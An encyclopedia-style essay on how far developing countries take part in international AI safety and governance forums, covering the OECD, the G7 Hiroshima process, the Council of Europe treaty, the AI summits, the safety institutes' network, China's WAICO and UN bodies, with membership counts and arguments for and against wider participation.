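# Regional representation in international AI safety and governance

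## What international AI governance is and what representation means

International AI governance consists of the laws, standards, declarations and institutions through which states try to steer how companies and public agencies build and use artificial intelligence. Most of it is less than ten years old. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich economies, adopted AI principles in 2019. The G7, a group of seven large advanced economies, added a code of conduct for AI developers in 2023, and the Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of 46 European states, completed a treaty in 2024. Few governments from Africa, South and Southeast Asia or Latin America helped write these texts, although those regions hold more than half of the world's people. In *Navigating the Global AI Governance Landscape*, the human-rights group Global Partners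 Digital (2023) counted more than 50 active international initiatives and found that European or American actors led most of the important ones.

Representation here means the part a country or region plays in making international AI rules. It has become a diplomatic issue in its own right. In November 2026 Barbados and the UN held a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown, where Barbadian prime minister Mia Mottley said that small states often have no say in rules that affect them, according to Berliner Zeitung's *Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit*.

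### Safety and governance

AI safety is the narrower term, covering work to prevent serious harm from AI systems through misuse, accidents or loss of human control. A laboratory that checks whether a chatbot will help a user make a weapon is doing safety work. A parliament that makes this check compulsory is governing AI, and so is a ministry that writes rules on automated hiring, where no lives are at stake. Safety and governance overlap most often on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific review with contributions from more than 100 independent experts, covers only these systems and the risks that arise at the edge of their abilities.

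Forums do not agree on what "safety" covers. Global Partners Digital noted that at the British summit of 2023, the word referred to advanced systems that escape human supervision. The Partnership on AI, an industry-led body, used it for harms that AI already causes, such as discrimination and surveillance. In *A new writing series*, a commentary for the Brookings Institution, Okolo (2025) argues that the dominant discussion follows a Western framework and favours abstract future scenarios over present harms to marginalised communities. In *The Evolution of AI Diplomacy at the UN*, Goldberg writes that developed and developing countries differ sharply in how they see the risks.

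A small state can want both protection from frontier AI and access to it. At Bridgetown, Mottley said that participants had urged support for an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). Participants also proposed regional pools of graphics processing units, the chips on which AI systems run, so that every country would have a basic level of computing power. A forum that discusses only loss of control may therefore have many members from poorer countries and still leave out access to AI, which they also came to discuss.

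### The main kinds of forum

Forums differ mainly in the condition a state must meet to join. *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Natorski, 2025) sorts them by whether outsiders can join and whether the forum existed before it took up AI. The newer forums tend to start with a few like-minded countries and add others later.

Clubs admit states that meet a standing condition, which is economic status for the OECD and the G7, and location in Europe plus shared standards on human rights and democracy for the Council of Europe. All three have opened their AI texts to non-members. The OECD's principles had 47 adherents by 2024, including nine non-members, and *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026) lists Argentina, Brazil, Egypt, Peru and Uruguay among the non-members. The Council of Europe opened its Framework Convention on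 AI for signature in September 2024, and the convention had 21 signatories in June 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). States anywhere will be able to join, but only after five signatories, three of them Council members, have ratified it. The Dutch government's Treaty Database, under *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, lists one ratification, by the European Union, and no signatory from Africa or from South or Southeast Asia. The convention is a binding treaty, while nearly every other international text on AI is soft law, meaning agreed principles or guidance that no court enforces.

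AI summits held by invitation have no permanent members, and the host decides whom to invite. Britain held the first at Bletchley Park in November 2023, where 28 countries, including the United States, China and India, backed a joint declaration. A new country can join within months, but the next host may not invite it back.

Some governments have set up AI safety institutes, public bodies that test advanced AI systems and study their risks. An international network links these institutes to coordinate their testing. Participation depends on technical capability, since a government without testers has little to contribute. India launched its institute in January 2025. The AI Governance Handbook's *Glossary of AI Governance Terms* records that the United States renamed its institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025, dropping the word "safety".

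Universal bodies are open to any member of the UN system. UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, adopted its Recommendation on the Ethics of AI in 2021 after negotiations among all its member states. In July 2026 the UN held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva, with participants from nearly 170 states, according to *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), a post on EJIL: Talk!, the blog of the European Journal of International Law. States still take part unevenly in the UN's work on AI, which Natorski attributes to procedural rules and diplomatic capacity as well as differing interests. China has meanwhile promoted a separate body, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). In July 2026, 29 states signed its founding agreement in Shanghai, according to *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ* (2026),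 an article on the Russian trade site Klerk.ru.

Regional bodies admit states by geography. The Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) released a Guide on AI Governance and Ethics in February 2024, and the African Union followed with a continental strategy that July. Neither binds its members. Okolo and Raji find the ASEAN guide's seven principles similar to those of the OECD, whereas the African strategy has a separate category for risks to African values, including the erosion of indigenous knowledge. Scholars call this norm localisation, in which regional actors reshape an outside norm to fit local beliefs and practice. A norm here is a shared expectation, binding or not, about how states or companies should behave.

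### Who belongs to the Global South

"Global South" is a loose name for the developing countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America, the Caribbean and the Pacific. Okolo and Raji prefer "Global Majority", which they use for countries in those regions that have historically been socioeconomically marginalised and whose people have been racially classified as minorities.

China, Singapore and the Gulf states don't fit either label well. China sides with developing countries at the UN, where their main bloc speaks as the "Group of 77 and China". Yet Okolo and Raji credit it with 69.7% of the world's AI patents, against 14.2% for the United States, and treat it as the exception to Western control of AI resources. Singapore had issued 25 AI governance initiatives by early 2025, by Okolo's count. The United Arab Emirates has its own family of AI models, Falcon. It appointed a minister of state for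 AI in 2017, and was the first country to do so according to *Noura Al Kaabi participates in Bridgetown Special Summit on AI Safety* (2026), a report by the Emirati state news agency WAM. Okolo calls India's safety institute the first in the Global Majority, which is true only if the group excludes Singapore, whose institute dates from 2024. Chile, Colombia, Costa Rica and Mexico are also hard to classify, because they belong to the OECD.

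A forum that admits China, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates can report three members from the Global South without admitting any low-income country.

### Seat, voice and influence

A state has a seat when it is a member of a forum or is invited to it. It has voice when it helps set the agenda, and influence when its participation changes the result.

The G7's Hiroshima AI Process shows how much these can differ. In 2023, under Japan's presidency, the seven governments agreed a set of guiding principles and a code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI. Outsiders had little room to comment. Global Partners Digital noted that the principles appeared three working days after the last deadline for public comments. A Friends Group for countries that support "the spirit" of the process followed in May 2024. Indonesia, Malaysia and Egypt joined it between February and October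 2025, according to *Latest Update on the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group and Partners' Community* (2025) by Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications. Indonesia, with more than 280 million people, was therefore joining in support of a text that seven other governments had finished two years earlier.

Not every member attends the group's meetings. The group had 66 members in March 2026, and 34 of them, including Japan, attended its meeting in Tokyo that month, according to the same ministry's *Outcome of the Second In-Person Meeting* (2026). Brunei and Laos had joined by the end of February 2025, the month in which Okolo described both as excluded from conversations about AI safety and governance. Both descriptions can be accurate, because a country can belong to the group and still be left out of those conversations.

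Egypt, Singapore and Thailand have some voice in the follow-up to the Hiroshima process. Under the action plan that the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group (2026) announced in Tokyo, Egypt's communications ministry helps to lead seminars on AI governance, and Singapore leads a joint study of how the Hiroshima code and ASEAN's guide fit together. Thailand's foreign ministry is to co-host a workshop that will collect Southeast Asian views to align a policy toolkit with the Hiroshima process and the OECD principles. The views are meant to fit existing texts, and no item in the plan reopens those from 2023. Okolo and Raji warn against this sort of arrangement, in which inclusion amounts to signing agreements "after they have been drafted".

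Influence does not always require full membership. The United States is only an observer at the Council of Europe, but according to Natorski, the most sensitive stage of the treaty talks took place behind closed doors at its request. An anonymous official also told Natorski that the chair of the OECD negotiations steered towards a text the United States could accept. States can also have a voice in a treaty without signing it. Argentina, Costa Rica, Mexico, Peru and Uruguay took part in drafting the Council of Europe convention, but of the five only Uruguay appears among the signatories.

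### What each kind of evidence can show

Judging representation requires evidence on who takes part, why other states stay out, and whether taking part changes anything, and no single kind of evidence covers all three.

Counts of seats, signatures and speeches are the best guide to who takes part. The UN Secretary-General's advisory body on AI found in 2024 that 118 countries belonged to none of seven prominent initiatives. Counts also depend on the counting rule. According to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026), 135 leaders raised concerns about AI during the General Assembly's high-level week in 2026, against three in 2017. Natorski, using a different tally, gives two mentions for 2017. Both figures show a rise, but a leader can mention AI in a speech without taking a position on it or achieving a result.

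A common refinement is the representation ratio:

representation ratio = (country's share of seats) ÷ (country's share of world population)

A ratio of 1 means that a country's or region's share of seats matches its share of the world's population. India has nearly 18% of the world's people, so on a 40-member body, the size of the scientific panel on AI that the UN appointed in 2026, seven Indian members would give it a ratio of about 1, and one would give it 0.14. The ratio can mislead where every state has one seat. In the 193-member General Assembly, India scores about 0.03 and Iceland more than 100, but this doesn't mean that the Assembly excludes India. The ratio works better for regions, or for bodies whose members are appointed as individuals.

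Declarations, strategies and statements show what governments are willing to endorse publicly. *Dialogue as Governance* reports that the statement by the Group of 77 and China to the UN's Geneva meeting did not mention human rights, dignity or freedom, while Uruguay's explicitly invoked international human rights law. This is good evidence of a divide, including one within Latin America's usual bloc. But the texts don't show who insisted on a phrase or whether a government acts on it. A resemblance between two texts also doesn't establish which influenced the other, since both may follow a third.

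Surveys can record opinions that do not appear in negotiated texts. They can test the claim that poorer countries rank AI risks differently from richer ones, if the sample includes people other than English-speaking specialists in capital cities. However, respondents' views may differ from the positions their diplomats press for.

Tests of AI systems measure how well the systems work for groups that are left out. Berliner Zeitung reported that Vukosi Marivate of the University of Pretoria, who sits on the UN's scientific panel, said in Bridgetown that models perform markedly worse in African languages and Caribbean creoles. Tests can show that such a gap exists and how large it is, but not whether a seat at meetings in Geneva or Tokyo would have narrowed it.

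The most direct evidence of influence comes from case histories, which follow one negotiation from first draft to final wording. Natorski's short accounts of the OECD and Council of Europe talks are examples. He relies on an anonymous interview with a government representative for how the chair steered the OECD talks, and on a press report for the closed doors at the Council of Europe. Case histories depend on the quality of such sources, and officials remember selectively and have reason to exaggerate their own part. One negotiation may also be unlike any other.

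Programme evaluations are relevant to capacity building, meaning the training, funding, computing access and institution-building that let a country use and govern AI itself. The Hiroshima group's plan includes many such offers, from a World Bank academy to online courses by Japan's development agency. A sound evaluation would compare officials who took a course with similar officials who did not, and check whether their ministries wrote different rules. Counts of people trained are far easier to collect, but they don't show whether the training affected those rules.

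## Arguments for and against wider participation

Most developing countries are missing from the smaller AI forums, and whether that matters depends on what participation is supposed to achieve. Advocates of wider participation argue that it is fairer, encourages compliance and brings in local knowledge. Others prefer to start with a small group, arguing that large groups agree slowly, that only a few states have frontier AI, that some governments reject human-rights conditions, and that development topics may take attention away from safety.

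### The case for including more countries

The moral argument for wider participation is that AI systems built in a few countries affect people everywhere, and people should have a part in decisions that deeply affect them. Adan's *The Case for Including the Global South in AI Governance Discussions* gives the example of a system that can generate misinformation, which people in any country can misuse once a company releases it. Podar, Baffour and colleagues, young advocates from the campaign group Encode, invoke the slogan "nothing about us without us" in their report *Bridging the International AI Governance Divide*. UN Secretary-General António Guterres made a similar argument in New Delhi in February 2026, when he said that a handful of countries could not decide AI's future, according to The Telegraph India's *We reject global AI governance*.

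One objection to wider participation is that people can have a say over AI through their own governments. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told the UN Security Council in September 2026 that Americans' representatives would legislate for Americans and that other countries should do the same, according to MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump's 'Superintelligence' Push to UN Security Council*. National laws can govern how hospitals or employers use AI inside a country, but they work less well for choices that a foreign company makes before its product arrives. Governments without their own experts also cannot negotiate confidently with AI companies and may end up leaving their lawmaking to foreign consultants, according to Bąk, Sarin and Mak's *The World Doesn't Need Another UN AI Declaration. It Needs Architecture* (2026).

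A seat among governments may not give a country influence over how frontier AI is developed and released. Chesterman (2026), in *Architecture Without an Architect?*, points out that a few private companies largely decide which frontier systems to build, how quickly, with what safeguards and when to release them. States still have power over markets, infrastructure and the companies themselves, so a seat is worth most if the states that host those companies also take part and are willing to act.

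The moral argument for wider participation is about people, but the UN gives each state one vote regardless of population. A ministry that doesn't consult citizens may not represent them.

The practical argument for wider participation is that AI rules need broad compliance. AI capabilities spread as development gets cheaper, and one lax state can undo a rule. Adan gives the example of software for designing biological molecules, which needs relatively little computing power. If one country lets a developer publish a tool that helps people make biological weapons, people everywhere can download it. Podar and colleagues worry about regulatory arbitrage, in which companies move risky activity to places with weak rules. They compare it to rich countries' firms shipping toxic waste to poorer countries in the 1980s and 1990s, which led governments to agree the Basel Convention. According to the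 Council on Foreign Relations' *The World Is Trying to Govern AI. The UN Wants In*, more than 80 countries are advancing AI strategies or laws based on differing principles, which makes it easier for systems deployed across borders to escape accountability.

However, states sometimes obey rules they did not help write. Adan concedes that many governments copied the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, and that the OECD's plan for a global minimum tax began with a small group and grew to more than 130 countries. But she argues that early exclusion can also breed mistrust that makes an agreement fail, citing the Multilateral Agreement on Investment, an OECD project of the 1990s, and the Anti-Counterfeiting Trade Agreement. In both cases, the decisive opposition came from participants, since France pulled out of the investment talks in 1998 and the European Parliament rejected the anti-counterfeiting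 agreement in 2012. The two cases are therefore weak evidence that exclusion caused the failures.

The case for wider participation depends largely on what a state gains by staying outside. Copying the GDPR makes it easier for a country's firms to do business with Europe. But a country that refuses to restrict a powerful AI tool may attract developers whom other countries turn away, so it has less reason to follow a rule written elsewhere.

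Adan, writing shortly before the Bletchley Park summit, also warned that exclusion would leave room for rival coalitions. She pointed to China's courtship of developing countries and to a new AI study group in BRICS, a grouping of large emerging economies. The founding of WAICO in 2026 fits her warning. But China took part at Bletchley Park, so its absence from Western-led talks can't fully explain why WAICO was founded.

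People in excluded regions may also know of harms that others miss. Podar and colleagues cite M-PESA, a Kenyan mobile-payment service they credit with lifting 194,000 households out of poverty. It also exposed users to new kinds of fraud and concentrated power in a few companies, and policymakers in the region had to work out responses. M-PESA is not an AI system, so this is only an analogy. Bąk and colleagues, who write about Southeast Asia, give more direct examples. They think debates driven by commercial and national-security concerns can overlook exploitative labour, gendered abuse, exclusion by language and the weakening of community ties.

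A small forum could draw on regional knowledge without admitting more governments, for example by commissioning research in Nairobi or Jakarta. A diplomat may also know less about gig work than the workers do. Bąk and colleagues partly accept this argument, since they want the UN Dialogue to commission regional research. But they object to officials consulting affected people only after drafting the options, and they would check whether those people's knowledge changed the conclusions. Giving every government a seat doesn't solve this problem. *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that the AI for Good Global Commission, which the UN launched in July 2026, includes heads of state and executives from Nvidia and Microsoft but no one from civil society.

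### The case for starting small

Stokel-Walker also reported that Annalena Baerbock, then president of the General Assembly, told a Geneva audience that agreement among 193 member states was "almost impossible". Each additional member brings interests that a text has to satisfy. In *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, a policy memo written before the 2025 Paris summit, Velasco, Martinet and colleagues (2025) accept that universal membership would give decisions more weight, but they expect it to dilute the focus and make agreement harder.

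A small calculation shows how quickly the difficulty could grow. Suppose that a clause needs unanimous support, and that each of n states objects to it with probability p, independently of the others. Then:

chance that no state objects = (1 − p)ⁿ

If each country independently has a 2% chance of rejecting an agreement, the chance that all 28 countries that backed the Bletchley declaration would accept it is 0.98²⁸, or about 57%. For all 193 members of the UN, it is 0.98¹⁹³, or about 2%.

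The calculation makes large forums look worse than they are, because governments coordinate their positions rather than objecting independently. When the General Assembly appointed the UN Scientific Panel in February 2026, Cyprus spoke for the EU's 27 members and 15 other states, and Uruguay spoke for the Group of 77 and China, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* (2026). If the 193 members formed 20 blocs, each with a 2% chance of objecting, the chance of unanimity would be about 67%. This is also only an illustration, and a bloc may be more likely to object than a single state, because one determined member can sometimes commit the rest to its objection.

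UN bodies can also decide by majority. The Assembly appointed the panel by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against. If each of the 193 member states had a 2% chance of objecting, fewer than four would object on average, too few to block a majority decision. However, outvoting the country with the leading AI companies has a drawback, because that country can decline to cooperate.

Negotiators can change the wording until fewer governments object, so the 2% isn't fixed. A large group may then produce a vague text instead of failing to agree. Bąk and colleagues warn of minimal consensus language that each country interprets for itself. A narrow task can help. Velasco and colleagues attribute part of the success of the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on ozone-depleting substances, to its clearly defined scope.

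Another argument for starting small is that only a few states host companies that build frontier AI, so if those states agree on safeguards, they can reduce much of the risk before anyone else joins. Velasco and colleagues proposed two tracks for the AI summits on this basis. Track 1 would cover the governance of the most advanced systems, and Track 2 would let a broader set of countries discuss how AI could serve the public interest. Membership of Track 1 would depend on criteria such as AI capability, jurisdiction over leading developers, expert talent and existing regulation. They suggested the EU and 15 states as members, including the United States, China, India, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates.

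No African or Latin American state is on the list. Spain and Italy are included but Kenya is not, even though the memo lists Kenya as a member of the international network of AI safety institutes. The memo acknowledges that it isn't easy to say which countries are "AI-leading". Track 1 members would also choose the summit hosts from among themselves, and a committee of them could propose whom to invite to Track 2. A country in Track 2 would have a seat and some say on public-interest topics, but little say in the rules for frontier AI.

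The memo responds that poorer countries already take part in global institutions that handle broader AI issues, and it recommends regular contact between the summits and the UN. Adan is one of its co-authors, although the memo states that they don't necessarily agree with every recommendation. Her earlier post also allowed for a "time and place" for talks among great powers. The dispute is therefore partly about when other countries should join, and whether those that join later could reopen what the core group had settled.

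The plan also assumes that the leading states want to agree. Kratsios told the Security Council that the United States would reject new global governance structures. Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on 'real-world harms'* (2026) reported that American officials were still talking to allies about coordinated responses to some national-security threats. A narrow agreement among a few allies therefore remains possible. Including China would be harder, but a group limited to American allies would leave out a major developer of frontier AI.

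Human rights are another reason to restrict membership. If every government can join, those that use AI for surveillance or censorship can weaken the agreed text. Lauren Lovelace of the US mission to the UN said in February 2026 that the United States would not cede authority to bodies that authoritarian regimes might influence, according to the Associated Press. The Group of 77's silence on human rights in Geneva gives this concern some support. A group of like-minded democracies can write a stricter text and admit only states that accept it.

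But this argument fits poorly with the previous one, because any group chosen for its AI capability would have to include China, and the Track 1 list also has the United Arab Emirates. Keeping a government out of a forum also doesn't stop it from using AI for surveillance. The Freedom Online Coalition, 41 countries that promote internet freedom, chose to argue its case inside the open forum. Its members welcomed the UN Dialogue and asked governments to base AI governance on international human rights law, according to Media Rights Agenda's *Freedom Online Coalition Welcomes UN Global Dialogue on AI* (2026). It is unclear whether they can get such language into a text that needs China's consent.

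Development topics could also displace safety, because ministers and their staff have limited time. Velasco and colleagues feared that a summit covering subjects such as the future of work would draw in many more companies and get caught up in disputes over social media. The summits' titles did move from "safety" in 2023 to "action" in 2025 and "impact" in 2026. In Geneva, the Group of 77 (2026) set out four priorities: capacity building, voluntary financing, practical follow-up to the Dialogue, and coordination within the UN. None of them concerns loss of control or other catastrophic risks.

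Wealthy states have also pushed safety down the agenda. France hosted the "action" summit, and Kratsios (2026), in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, welcomed the move away from safety and said that a focus on speculative risks isolates developing countries. Bąk and colleagues want the UN Dialogue to set up a permanent workstream on catastrophic risks, with members from every region. They also argue that capacity building is itself safety work, because a regulator who cannot evaluate a frontier model leaves everyone less able to detect problems. This argument applies to money spent on training testers but much less to money spent on data centres or AI tools for farmers, and the Group of 77 wants both kinds of help.

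### The United States and the Group of 77

The United States and the Group of 77 take opposing positions on who should govern AI, though the American position has changed. In 2024 the United States introduced a General Assembly resolution on safe, secure and trustworthy AI, with 54 co-sponsors, according to the *Joint Statement on the Proposed UNGA Resolution on Artificial Intelligence Systems* from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS). Under President Trump it has opposed the UN's new AI bodies. The United States was the only country to push back when the UN launched the Global Dialogue on AI Governance in September 2025, according to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*.

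American officials have given several reasons for opposing UN regulation of AI. They say the UN's mandate should centre on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid. They also say AI governance must be local because it must serve the needs of particular peoples. Kratsios argued in New Delhi that central bureaucracies slow the adoption of AI, and that a focus on risk entrenches the companies already in the lead. His government also sees AI as a contest for economic and strategic power, which it does not want the UN to regulate.

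The United States offers partnerships in place of universal governance. Kratsios announced new programmes to help developing countries pay for American AI systems, and a "Tech Prosperity Corps" of volunteers to help run them. In June 2026, according to IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026), State Department official Jacob Helberg urged free-market economies to work together on "innovation sovereignty", the ability to contribute to new technology without building every part of it at home.

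The Group of 77 sees AI primarily as a development issue. In Geneva it called the UN the most legitimate and inclusive forum for cooperation on AI, and said that governance cannot succeed if only the most technologically capable countries shape it. The group endorsed safe and secure AI, human oversight and safeguards against discrimination, but said that countries need concrete support to put these principles into practice. The South Centre, a policy organisation of developing countries, adds in its *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) that poorer states risk becoming dependent on foreign AI systems, some trained on those states' own data.

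The United States and the Group of 77 both defend national sovereignty, and both see a lack of money and technical skill as a barrier for developing countries. They disagree on who should provide the help. The United States offers American technology through bilateral deals, and Kratsios told potential buyers that the infrastructure would be theirs. The Group of 77 wants technology transfer, fair access to data and cooperation among developing countries, with the UN at the centre. Whether the American offer protects a buyer's sovereignty depends largely on whether the buyer can later change supplier or run the system without American consent.

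Part of the American objection is mistaken, because the UN Scientific Panel writes assessments, the UN Dialogue hosts discussions, and neither can regulate anyone. The worry that talks could lead to regulation has some basis, though, since the Group of 77 has called for "comprehensive international frameworks". Not all American companies share their government's view. At the Security Council meeting where Kratsios spoke, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic urged international cooperation on AI's risks, according to Anews' *US totally rejects' any attempt to control 'superintelligence* (2026).

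### Claims that evidence can test

Evidence cannot prove that affected people deserve a say, though it can show whether a seat in a forum gives them one. The other arguments rest on predictions about how states, companies and forums behave. Changes in membership often coincide with a new host or a new government in Washington, so it is hard to tell which of them caused a change in behavior.

| Argument | Evidence that would support it | Evidence that would weaken it |
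|---|---|---|
| Affected people should have a say | Newly admitted states consult their citizens and change rules that reach foreign developers | Companies make the same decisions whoever attends |
| Rules fail if states stay outside | Developers move to non-member states, or excluded states ignore the rules | Outsiders adopt and enforce the rules as often as members do |
| Excluded regions know of harms that others miss | Local tests or surveys find harms missing from existing texts, and new members get them added | Existing texts already cover the harms, or commissioned research would have found them |
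| Large groups agree on less, more slowly | On similar topics, larger forums take longer and make fewer specific commitments | Larger forums match smaller ones in speed and detail |
| Frontier states should agree first | An agreement among them changes what companies do and then spreads | They fail to agree, or serious harm comes from systems built elsewhere |
| Open membership weakens human rights | Universal texts drop protections that club texts keep | The protections survive negotiation, or club members ignore them in practice |
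| Development topics displace safety | Safety work shrinks as poorer states join, under similar hosts | Safety work shrinks because rich states lose interest, or new members ask for more of it |

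## Which countries sit in which forums

*Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), the final report of the UN High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence, found that 118 countries belonged to none of seven prominent AI initiatives. The figure is correct for those seven, but other reasonable samples would give quite different numbers. Most of Asia's people live in countries that belonged to at least one of the seven.

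### How the UN advisory body reached 118

The Advisory Body chose seven initiatives that cross regional lines and that the UN does not run:

- the OECD AI Principles (2019)
- the AI principles of the G20, a forum of large economies (2019)
- the group that drafted the Council of Europe's AI convention (2022–2024)
- a ministerial declaration by the Global Partnership on AI, a group of governments that supports research and practical projects on AI (2022)
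- a statement by G7 ministers (2023)
- the Bletchley Declaration (2023)
- the ministerial declaration of the AI summit in Seoul (2024)

A country counted as a party if its own government had endorsed the text or, in the Council of Europe's case, had joined the drafting group. Membership of the European Union or the African Union was not enough.

The seven members of the G7 (Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States) were the only countries party to all seven initiatives. Two countries were party to six initiatives, five to five, seven to four, ten to three, 23 to two and 21 to one. The other 118 countries were party to none.

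The 118 absent countries include 48 of the 54 in the UN's African group, 44 of the 54 in its Asia-Pacific group, 25 of the 33 in Latin America and the Caribbean, and one of the 23 in Eastern Europe. None are in the Western European and Others group, which here includes the United States, Canada and Australia.

Governments filled only 211 of the 1,351 possible places (193 countries in each of seven initiatives). The G7 countries held 49 of the 211, or 23%.

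### How the total depends on the sample

The Advisory Body left out UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of AI and two General Assembly resolutions from 2024. All of UNESCO's member states negotiated the Recommendation, so if it had been included, hardly any country would have scored zero. The figure of 118 therefore counts countries absent from selective forums. The omission makes sense for that purpose, since a universal text would hide the pattern, but it would be wrong to conclude that 118 governments had taken no part in international talks on AI.

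The G7 statement has a limited effect on these counts. Only G7 members could be party to it, so no other country could score seven. Without it, Australia and Türkiye would tie with the G7 countries at six out of six, and 118 countries would still be party to none.

Including the Council of Europe's drafting group affected the count more. The Advisory Body excluded regional initiatives such as the African Union's strategy and ASEAN's guide. The Council of Europe is also regional, but non-European countries joined its talks, and the Advisory Body treated the drafting group as interregional. The Advisory Body named only the seven countries at the top, but counting the initiatives' members and signatories from public records gives the same totals. These records show that Albania, Andorra, Moldova and a dozen other Council members were counted only because they belonged to this group. Without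 the group, the number of countries in none of the initiatives would have risen to about 134, and most of the additions would have been European.

Six African countries appear on the same lists. Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda backed the Bletchley and Seoul texts, Senegal belonged to the Global Partnership, Egypt had adopted the OECD principles, and South Africa is in the G20. The total counts endorsing a short summit declaration the same as spending two years in treaty negotiations, so it does not distinguish countries that wrote a text from those that only agreed to it.

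The 118 absent countries make up 61% of the UN's members but, by a rough calculation from UN population estimates, only about 30% of the world's population. India, China, Indonesia, Brazil and Nigeria were each party to at least two initiatives. The most populous absent countries were Pakistan, Bangladesh, Ethiopia, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Vietnam.

The count stops in 2024, and some of the 118 countries have since joined a forum. Brunei, Laos and Malaysia are in the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group, which the Advisory Body did not include in its count. Cambodia, Kazakhstan, Morocco and Thailand endorsed the 2025 Paris summit statement, and others have joined WAICO. At least 17 of the 118 have joined one or more of these three forums, though joining a friends group is a much smaller step than joining an organisation with a budget and a council.

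### Ten countries compared

The table covers seven populous Asian countries, with Japan, Singapore and Kenya for contrast. The second and third columns apply the Advisory Body's counting rule to each country. The fourth shows which countries were founding members of the international network of AI safety institutes, and the last gives each country's WAICO status in late 2026.

| Country | Initiatives out of seven, 2024 | Which ones | Founder of the institutes' network | WAICO |
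|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | 4 | G20, Global Partnership, Bletchley, Seoul | No | Not named |
| China | 2 | G20, Bletchley | No | Founder, has ratified |
| Indonesia | 3 | G20, Bletchley, Seoul | No | Founder |
| Pakistan | 0 | None | No | Founder |
| Bangladesh | 0 | None | No | Observer |
| Philippines | 2 | Bletchley, Seoul | No | Not named |
| Vietnam | 0 | None | No | Founder |
| Japan | 7 | All | Yes | Not a member |
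| Singapore | 4 | OECD, Global Partnership, Bletchley, Seoul | Yes | Considering an invitation |
| Kenya | 2 | Bletchley, Seoul | Yes | Not named |

"Not named" means that the official announcements and press reports on WAICO described below do not identify the country as a founder. The country may still have joined, and Kenya in particular may be among the African signatories.

Countries in the table are underrepresented in different ways. India was in as many of the seven initiatives as Singapore and was a founding member of the Global Partnership, but its share of seats in bodies with few members is low. Pakistan, Bangladesh and Vietnam, with more than 500 million people between them, were in none of the seven. Indonesia's three entries and the Philippines' two all come from endorsing declarations or principles, and neither country belonged to a standing body on AI in the sample. The reasons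 for these absences vary, and membership lists don't show them.

#### The network of AI safety institutes

Ten members founded the network of AI safety institutes in November 2024: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Nine are countries and the tenth is the EU, which may be one reason sources disagree on the network's size. In December 2025 the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The founders, including all EU countries, have about 14% of the world's population. None is in South Asia, and Singapore is the only one in Southeast Asia.

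Technical capability explains only part of this. In September 2024, the Advisory Body named six of the nine founding countries and the EU as examples of places with AI safety institutes or similar offices. It did not name Australia, France or Kenya, but they became founders two months later. India opened its institute in January 2025, too late to be a founder.

China was not a founder either, although Beijing has its own Institute of AI Safety and Governance. Zeng Yi of that institute led a study with a Cambridge researcher for the World Internet Conference, a Chinese-based organisation. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance for the Well-being of Humanity* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2025) credits the United States with promoting the network. The study's contributors include people from Brazil, Russia and Sri Lanka, so experts from outside the network do work together on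 safety, but without access to the network's joint tests.

#### WAICO

WAICO and the network appear to have almost no members in common. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026) lists Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan and Russia among the 29 countries that signed the founding agreement on 16 July 2026. AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026) adds Belarus, Brazil, Cuba, Serbia and Venezuela, and reports 10 African and 12 Asian signatories. Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam also signed on 30 and 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). BSS's *Bangladesh joins global AI body as WAICO observer* (2026) reported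 on 1 August that Bangladesh had decided to join as an observer.

China's foreign ministry said in November 2026 that Waico had 38 founding members, according to Xinhua. No G7 or EU country had signed in July, according to *The real purpose of Waico, China's AI club* in The Business Times. The founders that these sources name have about a third of the world's population, more than twice the share of the network of AI safety institutes. China alone accounts for about half of the founders' total.

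Thirteen of the named founders had not been party to any of the Advisory Body's seven initiatives. WAICO gave Pakistan and Vietnam a way into an international AI body, which older forums had not. Their gains so far are limited, however. The founders had all signed the agreement, but none had ratified it until China did in November 2026.

Joining WAICO may also lead a country to lose its place in another forum. In *Интеллектуальное большинство* (2026), a column in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, Anna Sytnik writes that Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica, an American-led alliance, in June and then became a WAICO founder. She also writes that Washington has drafted a warning that countries joining the Chinese system could lose their place in the American one. Singapore also belongs to Pax Silica and was still weighing its WAICO invitation in August. Sytnik sits on a BRICS expert council in Russia,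 and the draft warning has no procedure behind it. If Washington carried it out, adding up a country's memberships would make less sense, since joining one forum might mean losing a seat in another.

### Shares of the UN Scientific Panel

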